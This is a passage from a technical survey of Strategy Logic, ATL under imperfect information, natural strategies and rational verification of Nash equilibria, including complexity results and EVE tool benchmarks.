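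Their proof had a gap. *Exact Complexity of the Satisfiability Problem for Strategy Logic* (Pshenitsyn, 2026) credits Catta, Galimullin and Murano with finding it. The rest of the proof still established undecidability but left open whether some system of axioms could generate all valid formulas. *First-Order Coalition Logic* (Catta, Galimullin and Murano, 2025) raised this possibility again and gave a complete set of axioms for a simpler relative of Strategy Logic.

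Pshenitsyn then proved that no such system exists for Strategy Logic itself. Satisfiability is exactly as hard as deciding which statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers are true. In the proof, the first move of a game selects a number, and the action a strategy prescribes next determines whether that number belongs to a set. Since a strategy fixes an action for every history, a single strategy can encode any set of numbers. The proof needs only one temporal operator, X. Satisfiability becomes decidable if a bound on the number of available actions is fixed in advance.

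### One goal at a time

The one-goal fragment, SL[1G], avoids the high cost. Each of its strategic formulas consists of a sequence of quantifiers, then one binding for every agent, then a single temporal goal. With three agents, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ψ becomes

∃x ∀y ∀z (1, x)(2, y)(3, z)ψ.

The fragment also allows other orders of quantifiers. In ∀x ∃y ∀z (1, x)(2, y)(3, z)ψ, agent 2's strategy may depend on agent 1's but must ensure ψ whatever strategy agent 3 uses. Mogavero and colleagues prove that a formula of this form has no equivalent in ATL*. Model checking and satisfiability for the fragment are still both 2EXPTIME-complete.

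The complexity stays low because only one run matters at a time. If y comes after x in the formula, y's action after a given history needs to depend only on x's action after that same history. The algorithm can therefore quantify over single actions, one history at a time, instead of guessing whole trees, and further alternations do not add exponentials.

In exchange, the fragment cannot express comparisons between runs. The equilibrium formula compares three: the run produced by x₁ and x₂, the run in which agent 1 switches strategy, and the run in which agent 2 does. Allowing arbitrary combinations of goals under one set of quantifiers makes model checking non-elementary again. The model checker MCMAS has extensions for SL[1G] and for epistemic Strategy Logic, which adds operators for what agents know. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann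 and colleagues, 2026) determines the complexity of epistemic Strategy Logic on compactly described models.

### Strategies that depend on what never happens

When a formula ∀x ∃y φ compares several runs, the order of the quantifiers lets the choice of y depend on the whole of strategy x, including what x would do after histories that never occur. *Dependences in Strategy Logic* (Gardy, Bouyer and Markey, 2017) illustrates this with a game for one agent, who first moves to A or B and from there to one of two final states. In this game, a formula of this form can state that for every strategy x there is a strategy y that goes through B and ends in the same final state as x.

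Under the ordinary semantics the claim is true. If x goes through A, y goes through B and then copies whatever x does at A. But a run that passes through B never visits A, so an agent following y could not observe the action it has to copy. Whether this is a defect depends on what the formula is for. If x is a published program, y's designer can read the program to find out what x would do anywhere, but if y has to react to behaviour as it unfolds, nobody could carry out the strategy that makes the formula true.

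The obvious remedy is to let y's action after a history depend only on what x does along that history. Mogavero and colleagues had already defined such a semantics, which agrees with the ordinary one for SL[1G] but not for the claim about A and B. Two strategies x may differ only in what they do at A, and y would then have to act differently at B, which is not possible under this semantics. The claim is therefore false, but so is its negation, "some x has no matching y". Gardy and colleagues point out that a formula and its negation can both fail under this semantics, so a negative result from the model checker no longer means that the negation holds.

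Their repair first relaxes the restriction by allowing timeline dependences, in which a strategy introduced by ∃ may also react to the earlier moves, on the current history, of every strategy introduced by ∀, even one that comes later in the formula. They then limit how a formula may combine its goals. If two patterns of success and failure are acceptable and the goals are divided into two groups, exchanging the patterns' results for one group produces two mixed patterns, at least one of which must also be acceptable. "Both goals" and "at least one goal" meet this condition, but "exactly one goal" does not. The condition ensures that the possible results for any group of goals can be ranked from worse to better, so the algorithm always has a definite target and can reduce the problem to a parity game. In the resulting fragment, either a formula or its negation always holds, and model checking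 is 2EXPTIME-complete.

The equilibrium formula fails the test. Timeline dependences would also distort its meaning, because x₂ could depend on the moves of y₁ even in the run where agent 1 follows x₁, so the formula would no longer describe a fixed profile. The ordinary semantics avoids this problem because x₁ and x₂ are quantified first and so cannot depend on y₁ or y₂.

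## What agents can see and remember

ATL, ATL* and Strategy Logic, as defined so far, let a strategy depend on the complete state of the system. A bidder could base its offer on a rival's secret maximum, and a card player could choose a move based on everyone else's cards. To exclude such strategies, researchers specify in the concurrent game structure which states each agent cannot tell apart, and allow only strategies that the agent could carry out with what it sees.

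### Indistinguishable states and uniform strategies

For each agent i the extended model has a relation ~ᵢ between states, where q ~ᵢ q′ means that i cannot tell q from q′. It is an equivalence relation, so it sorts the states into groups that look alike to i. Within a group, i must always have the same actions available, since otherwise its options would reveal the difference. A memoryless strategy s for agent i is uniform if

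q ~ᵢ q′ implies s(q) = s(q′).

A uniform strategy for an agent with perfect recall must choose the same action after any two histories that look alike to the agent. Two histories look alike if they have the same length and their states look alike at every step, so the agent always knows how many steps have passed.

In one example, a sender has one message for a receiver that listens on either frequency A or frequency B. The sender does not know which, and it gets no feedback. The model has three states: onA and onB, in which the receiver listens on that frequency and has received nothing, and done, in which the message has arrived. In each step the sender transmits on A or B. Transmitting on the right frequency leads to done, and transmitting on the wrong one changes nothing. Once the model reaches done, it stays there. The sender cannot tell the three states apart.

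A uniform memoryless strategy takes the same action in every state, so the sender has only two of them, "always A" and "always B". Each fails for one position of the receiver. With perfect recall, the sender can count steps even though it observes nothing useful, so it can transmit on A in the first step and on B in the second, which delivers the message in both cases.

Bulling and Jamroga (2013), in *Comparing variants of strategic ability*, compare the four combinations of information and recall. For the sender, the question whether one strategy delivers the message in both cases has these answers:

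| | Sees the complete state | Cannot tell the states apart |
|---|---|---|
| No recall | yes: use the receiver's frequency | no |
| Perfect recall | yes: use the receiver's frequency | yes: first A, then B |

Recall makes no difference in the left-hand column, as always for ATL formulas with perfect information, but it does in the right-hand one.

How much "no recall" restricts an agent depends on how the model is written. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) points out that memoryless strategies can use whatever memory the states already contain. If we add a flag, visible to the sender, that goes up after the first transmission, then the strategy "A while the flag is down, B once it is up" is memoryless and uniform, and it works. However, adding b bits of memory can multiply the number of states by 2ᵇ.

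### Having a strategy and knowing which one

Suppose the receiver is listening on A. A sender without recall can deliver the message with the strategy "always A", but it has no way of knowing that this is the strategy to use. An agent has objective ability if some uniform strategy works from the actual state. It has subjective ability if a single uniform strategy works from every state that the agent considers possible. The sender therefore has objective but not subjective ability. Bulling and Jamroga's examples of agents with only objective ability include a garbage-collecting robot that runs the manufacturer's program and a Master's student who follows a supervisor's hint.

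Whether a guarantee should use objective or subjective ability depends on what is known when the strategy is picked. Objective ability is enough if an engineer who knows the starting state can install a program that works from there, since the robot need not understand why it works. If neither the agent nor its designer will know the state, as with a sender that leaves the factory before anyone has set the receiver, the guarantee has to be subjective. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) also uses subjective ability, with card games in mind, where a good strategy has to win against every hand the opponents might hold. *The Complexity of Synthesizing Uniform Strategies* (2013) shows a simple way to turn a question about subjective ability into one about objective ability, by adding an artificial starting state from which the opponent can move to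 any state that the player cannot tell apart from the real start. The player has objective ability from the new state exactly when it has subjective ability from the old one.

Security claims are harder, because they deny an ability. Subjective ability implies objective ability, so the stronger claim is that an intruder lacks even objective ability. Hardly any system could satisfy that claim, since even a burglar who knows nothing about a safe has the objective ability to open it by dialling the right combination. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the subjective reading for security protocols, where ability ought to depend on knowledge. Under this reading, the safe is secure if the burglar has no plan that he knows is certain to succeed. He could still make a lucky guess, and estimating its likelihood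 requires a model with probabilities. Recall matters here too, because a burglar who has unlimited attempts and remembers them can work through all the combinations, just as the sender works through its two frequencies.

A claim that a coalition has subjective ability must also specify whose uncertainty counts. In an example from Bulling and Jamroga, two robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2. The carriage stays in place if both push or both wait. It is now at 0, but robot 1 cannot tell 0 from 2, and robot 2 cannot tell 0 from 1. The robots want to keep the carriage away from position 1, which they could do by always waiting. However, robot 2 considers it possible that the carriage is already at 1. Bulling and Jamroga require the strategy to work from every state that at least one member considers possible, so the robots have only objective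 ability. If they pooled their observations, they would know that the carriage is at 0, the only position compatible with both views. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020) lists this pooled, or distributed, knowledge as one possible standard. It also lists common knowledge, which requires every member to know that the strategy works, to know that the others know it, and so on.

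The subjective reading also lets ATL* express knowledge without a new operator. The formula φ U φ is true exactly when φ is true now. So ⟨⟨i⟩⟩(φ U φ), read subjectively, means that φ is true in every state i considers possible, that is, i knows φ. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) notes that no such definition exists under the objective reading.

This kind of knowledge is defined without regard to the strategy the agent is following. After transmitting on A and then on B, the sender has observed nothing new, so its observations alone still leave all three states possible. But if it also considers its own strategy, it can conclude that the message has arrived. Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, make it possible to express such conclusions by treating each agent's strategy as part of the state. For agents without recall, the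 complexity of model checking their logic ranges from PSPACE to EXPSPACE (exponential memory), depending on which operators a formula may use.

### Why the step-by-step algorithm fails

The ATL algorithm for perfect information builds a strategy backwards from the goal, one step at a time. With imperfect information, it can report success when no strategy exists or failure when one does. Suppose the sender's model has a starting state in which the receiver secretly picks its frequency, and the algorithm begins with T = {done}. If the algorithm does not require uniformity, it adds onA because transmitting on A works there, adds onB because transmitting on B works there, and then adds the starting state. It reports success for a sender without recall, but its strategy takes different actions in states that look the same to the sender. If the algorithm instead adds a state only when the sender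 would know that the chosen action leads into T, neither action qualifies, because each fails for one of the receiver's two possible frequencies. The algorithm then stops at once and reports failure, even for a sender with recall, who could succeed by transmitting on A and then on B.

A more laborious method works for agents without recall. A uniform memoryless strategy assigns one action to each group of states the agent can't tell apart, so it is short enough for an algorithm to guess. The algorithm then deletes all transitions that conflict with the guess and runs an ordinary model checker on what remains. This puts model checking for a formula with a single coalition operator in NP. Nested operators require a series of guesses, one for each operator and state. In general, ATL model checking with imperfect information and no recall is complete for Δ₂P, the class of problems that an algorithm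 can solve in polynomial time if it may repeatedly call a solver for NP problems. With perfect information, model checking takes polynomial time without such a solver. *STV+Reductions* (2021) gives a range of Δ₂P-complete to PSPACE-complete for memoryless strategies. Guessing takes most of the time, since an agent with 40 distinguishable groups of states and two actions in each has 2⁴⁰ uniform strategies, about a trillion.

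Some extensions do not raise the complexity of model checking. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) adds operators that grant actions to agents or take them away during the evaluation of a formula, and model checking remains Δ₂P-complete. In the paper's example, two robots look after an elderly man whose medicine is in a stuck drawer. The first robot cannot open the drawer alone, but if somebody gives the second robot the "open drawer" action, the two can open it together, and the logic can express that they know this.

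### Recall makes the problem undecidable

No algorithm can decide ATL model checking for coalitions with imperfect information and perfect recall. Alur and colleagues announced this result based on a private communication from Mihalis Yannakakis, and for years people cited it without a published proof. Dima and Ţiplea published one in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

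Dima and Ţiplea's proof uses Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a head that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given Turing machine will ever halt. The proof turns any machine into a three-agent game in which ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is true exactly when the machine, started on an empty tape, runs forever. A model checker that could always decide this one formula would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such model checker can exist.

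A finite game cannot store an unlimited tape, so no single run contains the whole tape. Agent 3 chooses one cell, or one separator between neighbouring cells, for each run to follow. Agents 1 and 2 must respond to every choice agent 3 might make, so their strategies together must describe the entire tape at every moment.

Agent 3 makes its choice in an opening phase, in which the game alternates between states marked p₁ and states marked p₂. If it ends the phase after the third p₁, the run follows cell 3, and if it ends the phase after the third p₂, the run follows separator 3, which lies between cells 3 and 4. Agent 1 sees only the p₁ marks. It has seen three of them in either case, so it cannot tell cell 3 from separator 3. Agent 2 sees only the p₂ marks and cannot tell separator 3 from cell 4, because three of those marks precede both. The two agents' blind spots thus link the whole tape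 into a chain:

cell 1 ~₁ separator 1 ~₂ cell 2 ~₁ separator 2 ~₂ cell 3 ~₁ …

Uniformity now moves the head along this chain. Suppose the head is at cell 3 and the machine's table tells it to move right.

1. In the run that follows cell 3, agent 1 must play the action that stands for this move. Any other action leads to an error state, where ok is false.
2. Agent 1 must play the same action in the run that follows separator 3, because it cannot tell the two runs apart. The separator then enters a state that records the move.
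3. In the next step, agent 2 must play the action for this move at separator 3, again to avoid the error state.
4. Agent 2 cannot tell separator 3 from cell 4, so it plays the action there as well, and the head arrives at cell 4.

When the head moves left, agents 1 and 2 swap roles. If the machine halts, no action is correct at the head's cell, and the run that follows this cell ends in the error state.

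Each agent can work out what to play by simulating the machine, so the strategies themselves are ordinary. Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the problem is undecidable because the two agents' views interlock. A single agent could not form the chain. If cell 3 looked like separator 3 to it, and separator 3 looked like cell 4, then cell 3 would look like cell 4. All the cells would look the same, and the agent would have to act identically in every one.

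For a single agent the problem is decidable, because an algorithm can track the set of states the agent considers possible. The sender begins with {onA, onB, done}. Transmitting on A reduces this to {onB, done}, and transmitting on B then leaves {done}. A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets, so tracking them produces a larger but still finite game with perfect information. The same method works for a coalition whose members all see the same things. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) compares the one-player and two-player cases for the simplest kind of goal, reaching a certain state. With one player against an opponent, the problem is in P if the player sees everything and EXPTIME-complete if it does not. With two players against a third, it is undecidable if each of the two can see something the other cannot.

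One can still search for strategies with one bit of memory, then two, and so on, since every fixed amount reduces to the memoryless case. This search will eventually find a finite-memory strategy if one exists. Otherwise it never ends, and failing to find a strategy up to a given memory size does not rule out one that uses more. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2021) instead approximates the answer by checking parts of the formula on parts of the model where the problem is decidable.

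### Ranked views and public information

The chain also breaks if one of the two agents sees everything that the other sees. Suppose agent 2 observes the p₁ marks as well as the p₂ marks. It can then tell separator 3 from cell 4, so it need not act the same way in both. More generally, a system has hierarchical observation if its agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as those below it. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) proved in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* that ATL* model checking is decidable for all such systems, even with perfect recall. The ranking need only hold for what the agents have learned over the whole history, not for what they see at the moment, and it may change during a run.

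Even with hierarchical observation, model checking is non-elementary, as it is for Strategy Logic with perfect information. The 2020 paper extends the approach to Strategy Logic by attaching to each quantifier a description of what the strategy can observe. Model checking is decidable if the observations only become finer from the outermost quantifier to the innermost, a condition that can be tested in linear time. A formula's simulation depth counts the automaton operations that each add an exponential. For formulas of simulation depth at most k, model checking is (k + 1)-EXPTIME-complete.

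A chain of command can meet the condition if every superior sees everything their subordinates see. Colleagues who each have their own sensor usually do not meet it. The two robots with the carriage violate it because robot 1 can tell 0 from 1 and robot 2 can tell 0 from 2, but neither can do both.

A second way to recover decidability is to forbid private communication, so that all new information is public. In bridge, the players receive their cards privately, but from then on everybody sees every bid and every card played. Berthon et al. call this assumption orthogonal to hierarchical information. Bridge satisfies the assumption, but its players' information is not hierarchical, since none of them sees more than another.

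Belardinelli and colleagues require communication to be open only within a coalition. In their systems, whenever an outsider tells one member of a group A something, all members of A learn it, although they may start with different private information. Model checking is then decidable for ATL formulas about coalitions within A. They apply the result to a protocol by which a card proves to a reader that it is physically close. In the attack they consider, terrorist fraud, a distant card owner helps an accomplice near the reader to pass the test. The attack requires two strategies that depend on each other, which Belardinelli and colleagues say earlier verification methods could capture only crudely. In a real system, the absence of side channels needs to be checked, because the theorem does not apply if an outsider can send one conspirator a message that the other does not receive.

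### Strategies short enough to follow

One can also restrict how complicated agents' plans may be, instead of what agents see. *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2019) argues that a function from all possible histories to actions may suit a powerful computer but is unrealistic for simple robots and sensors, and for a human, who has to understand, memorize and execute the plan. A natural strategy is a list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". The agent carries out the first rule that applies, and the last rule always applies. The conditions may refer only to what the agent knows, so every natural strategy is uniform. A strategy's size is the number of symbols in its conditions, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k ψ means that coalition A has a natural strategy of total size at most k that ensures ψ.

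In one example, two robots collect the parts that a machine drops onto either of two conveyor belts. A part that arrives at an unattended belt falls and breaks. Both robots start at the first belt. Robot 1 sees its own position but not the other robot, while robot 2 sees only whether they are at the same belt. A joint strategy of size 5 protects every part, but none of size 4 does. In the size 5 strategy, robot 1 always stays, while robot 2 stays if it knows that they are not both at the first belt and moves otherwise.

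For agents with recall, the conditions are regular expressions over the sequence of past observations. The sender's plan becomes "if this is the first step, transmit on A; otherwise, transmit on B". A finite automaton can recognize each pattern, so bounding the size of the rules also bounds memory, which makes the problem decidable. Without recall, model checking takes polynomial time if k is fixed, although the bound in the proof has k² as an exponent and so grows quickly with k. If k is part of the input, the problem is Δ₂P-complete. With recall, model checking is in Δ₂P for fixed k and in PSPACE otherwise.

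The size of a strategy also depends on which labels the model includes. Jamroga and his co-authors give seven rules that take a rover through any maze without loops, even when fog sometimes blocks its view. The rules have size 101 if the rover has to infer the fog from not knowing what is in front of it, and size 51 if the modeller adds a label "fog", although the rover does the same thing in both cases. A claim that users can complete a task "with a strategy of size 10" therefore depends on the modeller's choice of labels.

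A short strategy is better evidence of what voters or customers can do than the existence of some function on histories. Limiting the size of strategies is riskier when the claim is about attackers. Even if no strategy of size 10 breaks a system, an attacker might write a thousand-line program that does.

Aruta, Malvone and Murano (2024), in *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability*, built the first tool for the logic of natural strategic ability. It generates natural strategies, starting with the smallest. For each one, it removes the transitions that conflict with the strategy and checks the rest of the model in the ordinary way. For strategies with recall, it unrolls the model into a tree of a preset height, so it examines histories only up to that length.

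Even a short plan may need more resources than an agent has. In *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025) model actions that use up a budget the agent cannot refill. A delivery drone, for example, uses some of its battery with every manoeuvre, and may not have enough charge for a route that its rules permit. Goals such as "keep a safe distance" can hold to a degree between 0 and 1, and the value of a formula is the highest degree that the coalition can guarantee with a strategy within its budget. Without recall, model checking takes polynomial time if both the size of the strategies and the budget are fixed, and it is Δ₂P-complete if both can vary; with recall it is in PSPACE. A budget that allowed only one transmission would also prevent the sender from trying both frequencies. But the models in this paper contain no indistinguishable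 states, so they could not represent why the sender needs a second attempt.

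## Checking what happens in equilibrium

Rational verification takes as input a system, an LTL goal γᵢ for each agent i, and an LTL formula φ describing the behaviour of interest. It checks φ only on the runs that arise from Nash equilibria. Except where noted, the agents in this section see the complete state, have perfect recall and use deterministic strategies.

### Four questions

The field has names for four questions about such a system:

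- E-Nash: does φ hold in at least one Nash equilibrium?
- A-Nash: does φ hold in every Nash equilibrium?
- Non-emptiness: does the system have any Nash equilibrium?
- Membership: is a given strategy profile a Nash equilibrium?

An algorithm for E-Nash also solves A-Nash and non-emptiness. To solve A-Nash for a formula φ, one runs the algorithm on ¬φ and reverses the answer. Non-emptiness is E-Nash for a formula that is true on every run. If a system has no equilibria, the answer to every A-Nash question is "yes", so it makes sense to test for non-emptiness first.

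*Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification*, by Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, shows how to answer E-Nash with a test for non-emptiness. It adds two agents to the system, one controlling a new variable p with the goal φ ∨ (p ↔ q), and the other controlling a new variable q with the goal φ ∨ ¬(p ↔ q). If φ is true, both added agents achieve their goals whatever they do. If φ is false, exactly one of them misses its goal, and it could have achieved it by flipping its variable at the start, so the outcome is not an equilibrium. The enlarged system therefore has an equilibrium exactly when φ holds in some equilibrium of the original system.

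### Threats on the shared channel

On the shared channel, the answer to E-Nash for GF s1 ∧ GF s2 ("both agents keep getting messages through") is yes, because taking turns is an equilibrium. The answer to A-Nash is no, because both agents sending forever is also an equilibrium.

The channel also has an equilibrium in which neither agent ever sends. Suppose each agent waits as long as the other waits, but sends forever once the other has sent. If agent 1 deviates by sending, one message gets through, after which agent 2 sends in every step and agent 1 never succeeds again. Agent 1's goal GF s1 still fails, so it gains nothing by deviating. This profile is an equilibrium, while the profile in which both agents always wait regardless of what the other does is not, although both produce the same silent run.

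The same kind of threat can make any run of the channel an equilibrium, since each agent can shut the other out at any time. E-Nash is therefore true for every φ that some run satisfies, and A-Nash is true only for φ that all runs satisfy. An ordinary model checker gives the same answers without needing the agents' goals as input.

The goals matter if the rules change slightly to give agent 1 priority, so that its message gets through whenever it sends, even if agent 2 sends too. Agent 1 can then secure GF s1 by always sending, so no profile in which GF s1 fails is an equilibrium. A-Nash is therefore true for GF s1, although ordinary model checking still finds runs in which the channel stays idle. For GF s2, E-Nash is true and A-Nash is false, because the agents may take turns in one equilibrium while agent 1 keeps the channel to itself in another.

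### Games made of variables and programs

Researchers often describe the system by what each agent controls instead of drawing the state graph. *Iterated Boolean Games* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge, 2014) analyses one such model, the iterated Boolean game, in which each agent controls some true-or-false variables. In every round, all agents set their variables at once, to any values. The game goes on forever, and each agent has an LTL goal that may involve the other agents' variables.

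In one example, player 1 controls p and wants GF(p ∧ q), while player 2 controls q and wants GF(¬p ∧ ¬q). If player 1 always chooses true and player 2 always chooses false, both fail, but this is an equilibrium because neither could succeed by changing strategy alone. Both succeed if they alternate between true and false in step. If they alternate out of step, p and q never agree and both fail, but this is not an equilibrium. Player 1 could keep p true until q is also true, then keep p false until q is also false, and so on, which would bring the players into step and satisfy both goals.

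Reactive module games are closer to real programs. In *From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking*, an agent is a list of guarded commands, each consisting of a condition and an update to the agent's variables. When several conditions are true at once, the agent chooses which command to execute, and a strategy is a rule for making these choices. Gao and his co-authors reduce the analysis of such systems to checking whether an iterated Boolean game has an equilibrium.

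A gossip protocol, which servers use to keep copies of the same data up to date, can be modelled as a simple reactive module game. Each server, or replica, is either serving clients or gossiping (exchanging updates). A serving replica may continue or switch to gossiping. A gossiping replica returns to service in the next step if at least one other replica is gossiping. Each replica's goal is to gossip infinitely often. Ordinary model checking finds runs in which some replica serves clients forever and never updates its data. No equilibrium produces such a run, because each replica can switch to gossiping on its own.

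### Why punishment is enough

Game theorists have long known that repetition can stabilise outcomes that would be unstable in a single round. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they play repeatedly, each can threaten to answer defection with defection, and cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Results of this kind are called folk theorems because they circulated among game theorists without a standard source. Gutierrez and colleagues prove versions of them for iterated Boolean games.

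For systems with a state graph, *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) characterises the runs that Nash equilibria produce in a form that an algorithm can use. A state is punishing for agent j if the other agents have a joint strategy that makes j's goal fail from there, whatever j does. A run is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium exactly when, for every agent j whose goal fails on the run, any departure j can make from it, at any step, leads to a state that is punishing for j.

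The condition is necessary because the other agents' strategies are fixed. If agent j could deviate to a state that is not punishing, then by definition j could achieve its goal from there against those strategies. Agent j would gain by deviating, so the profile would not be an equilibrium.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose all agents play the actions that produce the run, and if an agent j whose goal fails on the run deviates, the others switch permanently to the joint strategy that punishes j. Then j's goal still fails, so j gains nothing by deviating. An agent whose goal holds on the run has no reason to deviate.

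The argument holds only if a late punishment still works. GF s1 depends only on what happens in the long run, so the others can still punish an agent after a few early successes. By contrast, a single success satisfies F s1 permanently. The algorithm therefore has to record in the state how far each agent has got with its goal, so that a state in which agent 1 has already achieved F s1 does not count as punishing for agent 1.

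The punishers must also know whom to punish. On the channel, the state reveals what both agents did. In other systems, departures by two different agents may lead to the same state. Gutierrez and his co-authors let strategies depend on all agents' past actions as well as on the states, so the punishers always know who departed. Carrying out a punishment may prevent the punishers from achieving their own goals. Nash equilibrium permits threats of such punishment because nobody has to carry them out as long as everyone follows the run. Stricter notions of rationality exclude some of these threats.

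### The algorithm step by step

EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, is a tool that applies this characterisation to reactive module games. Its algorithm for E-Nash works as follows.

1. Turn every agent's goal into a deterministic parity automaton and run all these automata alongside the system. A state of the combined game consists of a system state and a state of each automaton. Each agent's goal becomes a numbering of the states, and the agent succeeds if the smallest number that appears infinitely often is even.
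2. Choose a set W of agents that are to succeed. All the others are to fail. If one choice of W leads nowhere, the algorithm tries another, up to 2ⁿ of them for n agents.
3. For each agent j outside W, compute the set of states that are punishing for j. This means solving a two-player parity game in which the others choose their joint action and j then replies. Adding 1 to each of j's numbers swaps odd and even, so the others win exactly when j's goal fails.
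4. Delete every state that is not punishing for all agents outside W. Also delete every joint action from which such an agent, by changing only its own part, could reach a state that is not punishing for it.
5. Search what remains for a run that satisfies φ and the goals of all agents in W. If there is one, the answer is yes. If no choice of W produces one, the answer is no.

In step 3, agent j replies after the others have committed, even though all agents act at once in the real system. This is correct because the definition of a Nash equilibrium holds the others' strategies fixed when considering j's alternatives. Those strategies are deterministic, so j can anticipate every action of the others when choosing its best alternative.

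The channel needs no extra automaton states. For agent 1's goal GF s1, state s1 gets the number 0 and all others get 1, so the smallest recurring number is even exactly when s1 recurs. In the version where agent 1 has priority, no state is punishing for agent 1, because it can always start sending and never stop. Any choice of W without agent 1 therefore leaves an empty graph in step 4. Every state is punishing for agent 2, so nothing is removed when W = {1}, and the search finds the run in which only agent 1 gets through. When W = {1, 2}, it finds a run in which the agents take turns.

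The search in step 5 looks for a run that meets several parity conditions at once. The algorithm rewrites these conditions as requirements of the form "if the run keeps returning to this set of states, it also keeps returning to that one". Finding a run that meets all of them takes polynomial time in the size of the graph.

When the answer is yes, the run and the punishments together give a finite program for each agent. To answer A-Nash, the tool searches for an equilibrium in which φ fails. If it finds one, it returns its strategies as a counterexample, much as a model checker returns a run.

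### How large a system EVE could handle

Gutierrez and his co-authors compared EVE with two other tools in 2020. PRALINE computes Nash equilibria for simpler goals, such as visiting certain states infinitely often. It builds a single two-player game whose size can be exponential in the number of agents, whereas EVE solves many smaller games one after another. MCMAS can test the Strategy Logic formula for a Nash equilibrium, but only with memoryless strategies. The table shows how many seconds each tool took to decide whether the gossip protocol has any equilibrium, on an ordinary desktop computer with a two-hour limit.

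| Replicas | States | Edges | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 760.65 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 2.30 | 10.06 | over 7,200 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 16.63 | 255.02 | over 7,200 |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 203.05 | 5,156.48 | over 7,200 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697.49 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |

EVE scaled best, but each additional replica still multiplied its running time by about 5 to 23. A system of 256 states, which is tiny for ordinary model checking, took well over an hour.

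E-Nash took longer. EVE needed 634 seconds for six replicas and exceeded the time limit for seven. For four replicas, PRALINE needed 548 seconds and MCMAS needed 3,258, and both exceeded the limit for five. The comparison favours EVE because the other two tools have no built-in E-Nash test and had to use the reduction, which adds two agents, and running time rises with the number of agents.

In a voting protocol, too, the number of agents mattered more than the number of states. Agents queue for access to a data item, and the others vote on each request. With eight agents, the model has only 9 states but 1,280 edges, and EVE took 167 seconds to test whether an equilibrium exists and 486 seconds to solve E-Nash. PRALINE took 2,160 seconds for the existence test with seven agents and timed out with eight.

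In another experiment, the tools gave different answers on two three-agent systems that are bisimilar, meaning that the same joint actions always lead to matching states. EVE found an equilibrium in both systems, while PRALINE found one only in the first. Strategies in PRALINE and MCMAS depend only on the states visited, so rewriting a model in an equivalent form can create or destroy equilibria. Such rewriting does not change EVE's answers, but they assume that agents can observe one another's actions. EVE was only slightly faster than PRALINE on these systems, taking 656 seconds compared with 790 on a version with 50 states. MCMAS found equilibria in the smaller versions of the first system but missed them once the model had 12 states, because it does not consider strategies with memory.

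A grid world shows that requiring φ can rule out every equilibrium. Two robots start in opposite corners of a grid with obstacles, and each wants to reach the corner where the other began. Both must move one square in every step, and φ requires that they never occupy the same square. Neither can block the other, so a robot that has a path to its corner reaches it in every equilibrium. The question for E-Nash is whether both can get there without a collision. In one 4 × 4 layout they cannot. Only one robot has two free squares where it can move back and forth while the other passes. In a second layout both robots do, and a safe equilibrium exists.

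On random layouts, E-Nash took 1.6 seconds on average for a 4 × 4 grid and 22.5 seconds for a 5 × 5 grid, although the average model grew only from 40 to 94 states. On the larger grid, a coordinate needs three bits instead of two. Since φ compares the robots' positions bit by bit, it becomes longer, and its automaton grows much faster than the formula itself. In all the experiments, EVE spent most of its time constructing the parity game rather than finding the equilibrium.

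### Where the double exponential comes from

With LTL goals, E-Nash, A-Nash and non-emptiness are all 2EXPTIME-complete. EVE's algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of states, exponential in the number of agents and doubly exponential in the length of the goals.

No algorithm can avoid the double exponential, because E-Nash includes LTL synthesis. Consider a game between a program with goal ψ and an environment with goal ¬ψ. If ψ holds in some equilibrium, the environment fails and no other strategy would let it succeed, so the program's strategy ensures ψ whatever the inputs. Conversely, a program that always ensures ψ forms an equilibrium with any strategy of the environment. The answer to E-Nash for ψ is therefore yes exactly when some program implements ψ.

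Membership is much easier, because the strategies are part of the input. If each strategy is a finite machine, the machines together produce one run, and the checker finds which goals fail on it. For each agent j whose goal γⱼ fails, the checker removes j's machine and keeps the others. This leaves a transition system in which only j has choices, and an LTL model checker can search it for a run that satisfies γⱼ. The profile is an equilibrium if no such run exists for any of these agents. In iterated Boolean games, this problem is PSPACE-complete, as is LTL model checking.

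Simpler goals make the other questions easier too. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, determined the cost of E-Nash for several combinations of goals and formulas φ:

| Agents' goals | Formula φ | E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for any fixed number of agents |
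| mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

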